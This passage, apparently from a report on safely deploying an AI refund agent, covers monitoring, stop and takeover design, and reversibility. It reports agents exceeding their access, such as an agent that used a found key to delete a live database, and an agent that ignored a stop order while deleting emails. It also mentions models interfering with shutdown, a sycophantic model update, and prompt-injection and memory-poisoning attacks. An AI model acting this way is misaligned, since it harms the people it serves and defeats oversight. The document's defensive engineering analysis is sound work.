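The airline could remove untrusted input by replacing the chat and attachments with a form where customers choose a booking and a reason from fixed lists. This would be safe but would not help customers whose problems aren't on the lists. Removing access to bookings would stop the agent from doing its job. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's power to pay refunds, either by having a clerk approve each one or by using an action gate that follows fixed rules. A good gate arguably counts as the "reliable" check that Meta allows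 in place of a person.

Meta discusses a similar travel assistant, which searches the web, holds a user's private information, and asks for human confirmation before it books anything or pays a deposit. If the user gives that confirmation, it helps protect against an outsider's hidden text, because the user doesn't want the wrong hotel. A customer's confirmation would protect the airline much less, since a fraudulent customer would confirm a fraudulent refund.

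Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to a diagram that labelled each pair of properties "safe", because untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. This interpretation makes the rule more consistent but harder to apply, because the airline has to decide which systems matter. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

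The rule would probably not have prevented the Replit deletion. The agent had access to a sensitive database and could change it, but Fortune's account mentions no untrusted input, so the agent had only two of the properties. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that companies still need least privilege.

Counting properties within a single session can also miss attacks that carry over into later sessions. If a fraudster's message plants a false note in the refund agent's memory, the agent may act on it in a later session that has no untrusted message. To account for this, the airline would have to treat every note derived from a customer's text as untrusted input.

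### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Since each safeguard has gaps, companies usually combine several. Suppose that two safeguards each miss 1 percent of wrong refunds. If they fail independently, both miss the same refund in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of cases, or 1 in 10,000. But safeguards can fail for a shared reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. If a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables both, and the rest are independent, the probability that both miss is approximately

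0.01β + (0.01 × (1 − β))²

With β at one tenth, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards miss | Three safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
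| 10 percent | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the refund agent proposes five wrong refunds a day, two independent safeguards would let one through about every five and a half years. If the safeguards shared a tenth of their failures, they would let one through about every six months.

Shared failures are common even when people try to avoid them, as Knight and Leveson found in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of one program. Agents built on the same AI model also tend to fail together, according to experiments that Pan and colleagues cite. Different models can share weaknesses too: in Dziemian and colleagues' red-teaming competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on every other model. If the airline used a second model to review the first one's refunds, and both read the fraudster's text, an injection that worked on one might well work on the other.

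The airline can reduce the overlap by using safeguards that work in different ways and rely on different information. A reviewing model could see only the proposed refund and the airline's records, not the customer's message. An action gate with fixed rules doesn't respond to persuasive text, but the gate and the model would still both fail if they relied on the same outdated fare page.

The 1 percent figures also hold only if nobody is looking for the exceptions. According to Willison, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had let almost no attacks through in their original tests, but attackers who kept adjusting their text beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. If two filters each miss 90 percent of such attacks, together they miss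 at least 80 percent, even if they catch entirely different ones.

### Delay, staff time and the threats that remain

Fixed checks add almost no delay. Muruaga's gate made 99 percent of its decisions in less than a quarter of a millisecond, excluding network delays. CaMeL's second model is slower. Tallam and Miller estimate, from the response times of GPT-4, an older model, that reading ten emails this way could take more than ten seconds. People also have to write and update the rules. CaMeL needed 28 policies for AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and Muruaga's gate needed three to seven banned pairs for each group, plus some longer banned sequences.

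Human approval takes more staff time. Suppose 300 of the airline's thousand daily requests lead to a refund and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, or ten hours a day in total. If 45 of those refunds are above 200 euros, checking only those takes an hour and a half, but fraudsters can then avoid the check by requesting smaller amounts.

Clerks may also stop paying attention. If one proposed refund in a thousand is fraudulent, clerks who check all of them will see a fraudulent one about every three days. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers also worry that people who have to approve everything may start to approve without reading. The airline could occasionally add a fraudulent test refund to the queue and count how many the clerks miss. It could then use that miss rate in the calculations above.

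OpenAI warns that if strict security controls make legitimate work difficult, people may switch to tools with fewer controls. For example, an airline employee tired of waiting for approvals might paste customers' messages into a personal chatbot, where none of the airline's limits apply.

Even if every safeguard works, a dishonest customer can still commit fraud while using the agent as intended. Someone who has bought a ticket with their own card might send a forged death certificate and ask for a bereavement refund. The booking, card and amount are all correct, and the request contains no hidden instructions. The airline's records can show whether the customer took the flight, but not whether the certificate is genuine, so a clerk or the certificate's issuer has to check it.

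## Stopping, taking over and undoing

Permission limits and action gates reduce the harm the refund agent can do, but staff still need to be able to stop it, do its work themselves and reverse its mistakes. Each of these takes time, and some mistakes can't be reversed.

### A design for taking control

ISO/IEC define a control point as any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a software function or a physical switch. The span of control is the set of control points that serves one purpose. The refund agent might have five control points: the payment switch in the refund tool, the queue of new conversations, the reply channel in each chat, the agent's access keys and the process that runs the model. A clerk who wants to hold payments needs only the payment switch. To take over one conversation, the clerk needs that chat's reply channel and its refund permission.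 A supervisor who shuts the agent down needs all five.

A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points, and disengages by releasing them. Engaging is separate from giving commands, just as a driver can take the wheel without turning it. If a clerk takes over a customer conversation from an AI agent that can still use the refund tool, both may pay the same refund. The software should allow only one controller per conversation at a time, and confirm to the clerk that the agent's access has ended. When the clerk hands the conversation back, the agent needs a record of what the clerk did, or it may pay the refund again.

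The agent could have four states:

| State | What the agent can do | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Read, reply and pay within its limits | A clerk releases control, or a supervisor restarts the agent after checks |
| Paused | Finish its current reply, but pay nothing | A clerk presses hold, an alarm goes off, or the log stops updating |
| Under human control | Draft replies for a clerk to send | A clerk takes over, or the agent passes on a case |
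| Shut down | Nothing, because its keys no longer work | A supervisor orders it, staff confirm an attack, or a pause fails |

ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe, so the agent should pause if staff can no longer monitor it. For example, the payment service could require a signal from the control software every ten seconds and stop paying if the signal doesn't arrive. A broken connection would then stop payments instead of leaving the agent in the "out of control state", where it can't receive or carry out commands.

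ISO/IEC suggest that if a system fails to reach a new state, it can go back to the original state and either retry or stay there. That would be a bad rule for a failed pause. If an airline tried to pause an agent that pays refunds and the pause failed, the agent would go on paying them, so the airline should shut it down instead.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so stopping a model must not depend on its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would have stopped the deletions whatever the model did.

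### How much happens before a stop

The damage before a stop depends on how fast the agent acts and how long people take to respond:

harmful actions = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a fault sends the refund agent through a list of old bookings, and it pays 30 wrong refunds a minute. Staff take ten minutes to notice, two minutes to get a supervisor's approval and half a minute to stop the payments:

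30 × (10 + 2 + 0.5) = 375

At the airline's average of 100 euros per refund, that is 37,500 euros. If the fault started just after midnight, even the daily cap of 45,000 euros would not stop it in time. Other changes would help more:

| Change | Wrong refunds paid in the 12.5 minutes, or before an earlier stop |
|---|---|
| None | 375 |
| The stop button works instantly | 360 |
| Staff notice after one minute | 105 |
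| The refund tool has a cap of 5,000 euros an hour | 50 |
| Software holds payments after ten refunds in a minute, with the same half-minute to stop | 25 |
| A clerk spends two minutes approving each refund | At most 6 |

A faster stop button barely helps, because most of the delay is in noticing the problem. The hourly cap works even if nobody notices, but it still allows 50 more refunds every hour, or 400 over an eight-hour night. The automatic hold can miss a slower fault. If refunds went out at nine a minute, the hold would never trigger, and about 112 would go out in the same 12.5 minutes.

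An automatic hold will also sometimes be triggered by a false alarm. ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources it uses plus its effects on the surroundings, which here means clerks' time and customers' waiting. On an ordinary day, holding payments for an hour delays about a dozen genuine refunds. That is a minor harm compared with paying hundreds of wrong ones, so the airline can let software hold payments without asking anyone and have a person decide when to restart them.

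### When stopping does harm

If a hold arrives after the agent cancels a customer's ticket but before it pays the refund, the customer has neither a seat nor the money. Databases avoid this problem with transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or all fail. But the airline can't easily put its booking system and an outside bank's system into one transaction.

The usual alternative is a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a series of small transactions, each paired with an operation that compensates for it. If a stop interrupts the refund, software can reinstate the ticket, provided that nobody else has bought the seat. Sagas are harder to use with agents because agents choose their steps as they go. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once,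 undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

The airline could therefore have two kinds of stop. An ordinary pause would let the agent finish its current refund but block new ones. An emergency stop would block payments immediately and give clerks a list of unfinished cases. The emergency stop is the right choice if an attacker may have started the current refund.

Other parts of the business may also depend on the agent. If it stops, its thousand daily requests go to clerks. At ten minutes each, handling them would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. During a snowstorm, a full shutdown could leave stranded passengers without help, which would not meet ISO/IEC's definition of a safe state. Pausing only the payments would let the agent keep answering questions.

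### What staff can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. Software can always remove text from the context, but some changes in the world are permanent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without another person's help.
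- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Few of the refund agent's important actions meet all three:

| Action | Closest thing to an undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a false note about a customer | Restore the old note | Decisions based on the false note |
| Cancels a ticket | Reinstate it | Another passenger in the seat |
| Pays a wrong refund | Ask the recipient or the bank to return the money | A loss, if they refuse |
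| Emails passport details to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger's knowledge |

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes by how far people can undo their effects. Sending information to outsiders belongs in the highest, least reversible class, even if someone can delete the stored message. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, their draft list puts 115 in that class. The classes are hard to apply. When one of the authors reviewed 148 ratings with AI help, only 75 matched the list and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

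Restoring even a perfect backup can do harm if people have worked on the data since it was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file removed an agent's edit but also erased later work by someone else. Software that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. If an airline restored its whole booking database to its state at noon, it would recover tickets that an agent had wrongly cancelled since then, but lose every booking made in the meantime. Reversing the agent's changes one by one would be better, but requires a log of each change.

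Research on undoing agents' actions is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that an undo screen mark the steps it can't reverse. Otherwise, a clerk might press "undo" and wrongly believe that a payment had been reversed.

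### Railway's deleted database

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, kept its data with the cloud company Railway. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a task in a test environment.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access key on the user's computer and used it to delete the data through Railway's API, the interface for other software. Railway's web dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the data immediately. The key gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered keys with narrower access. The deletion spread to the backups, so they seemed to be gone.

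Railway recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder reported in a 27 April message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups. The airline could have the same gap if its hold button covered refunds made in the chat but not those made through an older interface that the agent could also reach.

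Abdelwahab writes that the problem can't happen again, but the 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted a database on Friday evening, the delay would run out on Sunday evening, before most office staff returned. Replit (2025), the company whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, introduced a seven-day retention period for deleted databases. Neither delay helps if an agent overwrites records instead of deleting them. To recover overwritten records, a company needs backups that the agent has no permission to change.

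Railway also offers staged changes, which collect in a batch and take effect only after the user reviews them and presses a button. The airline could stage refunds by holding each one in a queue before the money leaves. With a ten-minute wait, the faulty agent would pay refunds for only the last 2.5 of its 12.5 minutes, or 75 refunds instead of 375. A 15-minute wait would prevent all of them, as long as the stop also froze the queue. Few customers would mind waiting 15 minutes longer for a refund.

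### How quickly people take over

Much of the evidence on human takeover comes from cars that drive themselves but alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers typically took much longer than the average, so a system designed for the average driver would leave the slowest without enough time.

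After drivers react to a takeover request, they also need time to regain control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting. Cars may give far less warning than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars, which issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane.

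Giving drivers more warning before they must take over helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that very early requests can seem like false alarms, and that long waits can make drivers less alert. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a margin.

A clerk who takes over from the refund agent has to read the conversation and work out what the agent has already done, which takes minutes. The airline can time this in drills and plan for its slower clerks. Payments should be on hold before a clerk takes over, so that the airline doesn't lose money during a slow handover, even though the customer waits longer.

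### Whether people read what they approve

People who supervise machines may accept the machines' output without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Pan and colleagues list it among the human causes of AI failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when a research company replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

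Anthropic published these results to promote its own alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, a tired reviewer seems to add little to a good automatic check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

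Yan had 113 people who don't work in software each supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. The day included seven actions that went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action approved 40.3 percent of those seven. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since most of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a fifth let it post publicly that they were travelling.

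Other participants first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. They received fewer requests than the people who had to approve every action, but blocked fewer of the excessive ones. The airline's rule that refunds go only to the original card avoids this problem because clerks have nothing to approve.

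A request for approval should also say what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. A clerk asked to approve a payment should see "Pay 400 euros to a card that did not buy this ticket", not the name of a software function.

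Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software worker described refusing several requests, but the agent carried on another way. If a clerk refuses a 500-euro refund, the refund tool should block further payments on that booking. Otherwise, the agent may offer 490 euros instead.

The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users use full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is less suitable for refunds unless they wait in a queue before being paid.

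### Testing whether a model can be steered

Stopping a system is only one kind of control. Engineers also ask whether they can steer it to a chosen result. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. For a simple linear system, the state x changes at each step according to

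xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ

where u is the input, and A and B are matrices. If n numbers describe the state, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the inputs can push the state in n independent directions. Take a cart whose state is its position and speed. A push changes only the speed, but the speed then changes the position, so pushes can control both.

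Nobody has simple equations for a language model, so *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from researchers at Apple, tests models by sampling. It treats a conversation as the system and the user's messages as its inputs, and measures one feature of the replies, such as how formal they are. The reachable set for a given opening contains every value of that feature that some series of messages can produce. The model is controllable over a range of values if every value in the range is reachable from every opening.

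To estimate a reachable set, they divide the range into N bins and ignore any bin that their messages reach with a probability below p. To find all the other bins with confidence 1 − δ, they need at least N samples and at least

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With one bin and 95 percent confidence, the sample-size formula gives the rule of three again. With ten bins and p and δ both at 5 percent, it gives 104 samples. The method repeats the sampling for many openings and keeps only the values reached from all of them. Finding the values that can be reached from at least 90 percent of openings takes 57 openings, if the allowed error and the chance of exceeding it are both 5 percent. Each opening's reachable set must then be estimated with much more than 95 percent confidence, because errors accumulate over the 57 estimates.

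Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories at a requested level of formality, and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target even after receiving their exact score.

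Larger models did better, but even models that could produce every value did not reliably produce the requested one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Results also depended on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing text of a requested length, but when asked to draw up to 20 objects, even the best image model was off by a median of 3.52.

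These models are far smaller than the ones an airline would probably use, and the guarantees apply only to the messages, openings and measurements in each test. Still, the results show that a model can follow some instructions well and others poorly. The airline could use the same method to test, from many different points in a chat, whether a clerk's message reliably makes the agent hand over the conversation.

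For security, the airline wants some results to be unreachable, such as a refund to a stranger's card. Sampling is weaker evidence that they are unreachable, because it leaves out results with a probability below p, and a fraudster may find the one message that produces them.

### Can anyone fully control an advanced AI?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people could not fully control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's, or the superintelligence that might follow. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he points out that nobody has formally established that people could control either, and he collects arguments and evidence from several fields that full control is impossible. In *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen make the same claim about general AI that can improve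 itself.

Deciding what control means is part of the difficulty. Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* illustrates Yampolskiy's four types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car under implicit control stops at the first safe place. A car under aligned control works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines the fourth type, delegated control, as the AI deciding for itself what is best for the person in the long term.

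The more a self-driving car interprets its passenger's orders, the less likely a badly worded order is to cause danger, but the less the passenger decides. *Impossibility Results in AI* also notes that human control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

A mathematical argument supports part of the pessimistic case. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. If such a checker existed, someone could build an AI that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this AI, which would produce an unacceptable output if approved and only acceptable outputs if rejected.

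But Melo and colleagues point out that this result concerns arbitrary AI systems. Engineers can instead build one that they can check. If a model always finishes its calculation, a separate program can check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a safe default. The combined system then meets the program's standard whatever the model does, but writing that standard is hard.

The standard for the refund agent can be short. The action gate already checks the booking, amount and card, and a step limit can ensure that each conversation ends. Nobody knows how to write an equally complete "do no harm" standard for a general-purpose AI, so the reply doesn't refute Yampolskiy's claim about much more capable systems.

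## Monitoring, incident reports and repairs after deployment

Some of the refund agent's failures will appear only once real customers use it. The airline then has to notice them, find their causes, repair them and check that the repairs worked. Engineers call this loop a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The US military used it for hardware long before AI agents, and *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995) describes its purpose as improving reliability through the timely, disciplined use of failure and maintenance data.

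### One failure, from log entry to repair

On 31 March, an accountant compares the month's refunds with the bank statement and finds that a customer who was owed 180 euros received 360. The agent's log has four entries for the case:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Agent asks the refund tool to pay 180 euros |
| 14:02:40 | Tool reports that the payment service did not answer in time |
| 14:02:41 | Agent asks the tool to pay 180 euros again |
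| 14:02:43 | Tool confirms the payment |

The airline then works through the loop:

1. Report. The accountant records what happened, how much it cost and which versions of the model, instructions, refund tool and fare rules were running.
2. Analysis. Engineers find that the first payment had gone through and only its confirmation was late. Among the month's 30,000 requests they find 40 such timeouts, 12 of which led to a double payment. In the other 28, the first payment really had failed and the agent was right to try again.
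3. Corrective action. An instruction never to retry would leave customers like those 28 unpaid. The engineers instead give each refund a reference number, and the payment service ignores any second request with the same number.
4. Verification. The engineers check that double payments have become rarer because of the repair.

The airline should verify the repair by counting double payments per timeout, because counting them per request can mislead. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests in the ten days after the repair and pays nobody twice. At the old rate, the airline would have expected four double payments, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2 percent. But the payment service may have become faster and timed out only twice. Since 30 percent of timeouts used to cause a double payment, the chance that neither of those two would have done so without the repair is 0.7²,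 or 49 percent. The airline would need nine timeouts without a double payment to bring that chance below 5 percent. It can get them in an afternoon by forcing timeouts in a copy of the system, and it should repeat that test before every later release.

Pan and colleagues recommend recording which versions of the model, documents and tools were in use at every failure, so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after a repair. A repair may mean retraining the model or tightening the check that allows or blocks its actions. They also note that it remains difficult to tell from an agent's records what kind of fault occurred and where, even when monitoring is good enough to support a quick return to an earlier version.

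### Time to detect and time to repair

Time to detect runs from a fault's first harmful effect until the people responsible recognise the problem, and time to repair runs from then until the system works correctly again. If the first double payment went out on 1 March, the airline recognised the problem on 31 March, and engineers installed the reference numbers on 2 April, detection took 30 days and repair took two. Checking payments against the bank statement every day would have limited the double payments to two or three instead of about a dozen, while a faster repair could have prevented only one.

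The airline should not rely on an accountant alone to monitor its agent. Pan and colleagues suggest tracking changes in the inputs, tool errors, unusual sequences of calls, and how often staff override the agent. They would match the response to the severity of the problem, from extra logging, to pausing the agent or asking a person to confirm, to isolating the whole system. They judge the monitoring by the dangerous actions it misses, the false alarms it raises, the time it takes, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they have an effect.

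### Service-level targets and error budgets

An airline that investigated every slow reply as thoroughly as a double payment would never finish. Operators of large online services therefore decide in advance how much failure they will accept. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines such an objective as a target value, or range of values, for some measured level of service. A target of 99.9 percent availability over 30 days, which is 43,200 minutes, allows 43.2 minutes of outage. For the refund agent, the airline could instead count the share of requests that get an answer in time:

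| Target | Outage allowed in 30 days | Failed requests allowed out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 300 |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 30 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 3 |

The allowed failures are called the error budget. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers want to release changes quickly, while the engineers who run the service want fewer changes because each one is risky. They can settle this by measuring how much of the budget is left. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out, and then releases stop while everyone works on reliability. If a bad update caused 12 of the refund agent's requests to fail, it would use up 40 percent of a monthly budget of 30 failures.

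Google does not aim for perfect reliability, because the next improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the last, and users often can't tell the difference. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time will not notice whether a service works 99.99 or 99.999 percent of the time.

This reasoning suits slow and failed replies, which annoy customers but do little lasting damage. It does not suit rare, severe harm, because a passport scan sent to a stranger uses up no more of the budget than a late reply. With a budget of 30 failures, the airline could leak one passport and still have 29 left. Google gives a similar example of a contacts application: if profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly, but if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down is appropriate.

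For severe failures, listing events that always lead to a pause and an investigation makes more sense than setting a stricter target. A payment to a stranger's card, for example, would lead to both, whatever budget remained. If the airline instead allowed one leak per million requests, its monthly budget would be 0.03 leaks, so a single leak would use up almost three years' worth. A month without a leak would be almost no evidence that the agent had met the target.

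Availability figures also miss many of the agent's mistakes. If the server promptly returns a wrong answer about bereavement fares, ordinary monitoring counts the request as successful. The airline has to check a sample of answers to estimate how many were correct.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users, monitor it, and then release it to more users. Google calls this canarying and notes that engineers have to decide how large the first group should be and how long to wait.

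A small service may have to wait days for a gradual release to reveal a failure. Suppose a new version of the refund agent mishandles one request in a hundred. The airline needs about 300 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it gives the new version 5 percent of its thousand daily requests, that takes six days. A full release would reach 300 requests in about seven hours, but if staff then took a day to notice the problem, the agent would mishandle about ten more requests in that day, compared with one every two days at the 5 percent stage.

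Rollback means returning to the previous version. For the refund agent, the airline has to restore the model, instructions, tools and fare rules that it tested together. It cannot do this if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Rollback also does not recover any money the new version paid out or delete any false notes it saved in memory.

Any change to the model, instructions or tools can make earlier test results out of date. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, shows how small the change can be. To make its coding agent less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. It found no problems in several weeks of internal tests. After the release on 16 April, users complained about the agent's quality. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests,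 removing lines from the instructions one at a time to measure their effect. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Two other changes had already been causing complaints. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning, and reversed the change after 34 days. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent keep forgetting its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and staff's own use of the product, and lasted 15 days.

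Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

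OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal, a score that the model learns to raise during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

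OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the update.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because such tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped to cause it. An airline that used customer ratings both to train and to test its refund agent would run the same risk, since few customers complain about a refund they did not deserve.

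OpenAI monitored early use and users' feedback, which made it clear by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore detected the problem about three days after the release began and took about two more days to repair it.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The testers were right this time, but vague unease will often be wrong. Delaying a release for a few days to investigate still seems reasonable, as long as testers do not have to prove their case before anyone looks into it.

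### Three bugs behind Claude

The models themselves did not have to change for Claude's answers to get worse in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September and reached the last platform by 18 September |
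| Servers had a wrong setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A new release exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word could drop out of consideration | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The compiler bug was exposed when Anthropic removed a workaround it had added in December 2024, after finding that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next token. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and deleted the workaround because they believed they had removed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. That fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work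 once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and staged releases all missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still pass a test. The test results also varied too much by chance to reveal a small decline. Privacy rules made diagnosis harder because they restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those nobody has reported.

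Users noticed the problem first. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

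The wrong-server fault affected few requests, but about 30 percent of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, accepting a small loss of speed, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems matters most for the wrong-server fault, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not detect it.

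An airline that rents a model can run its own daily check with fixed requests, but a small check could easily have missed this fault. If each request had a 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, then on 45 percent of days none of a hundred test requests would have gone there. Even on the other days, the one or two affected answers might well have been correct. The check would have been far more useful at the end of August, when the fault was at its worst.

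### The warning of 27 June

In both cases, the company's monitoring was too weak or too slow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in time, and staff decided they did not need to stop.

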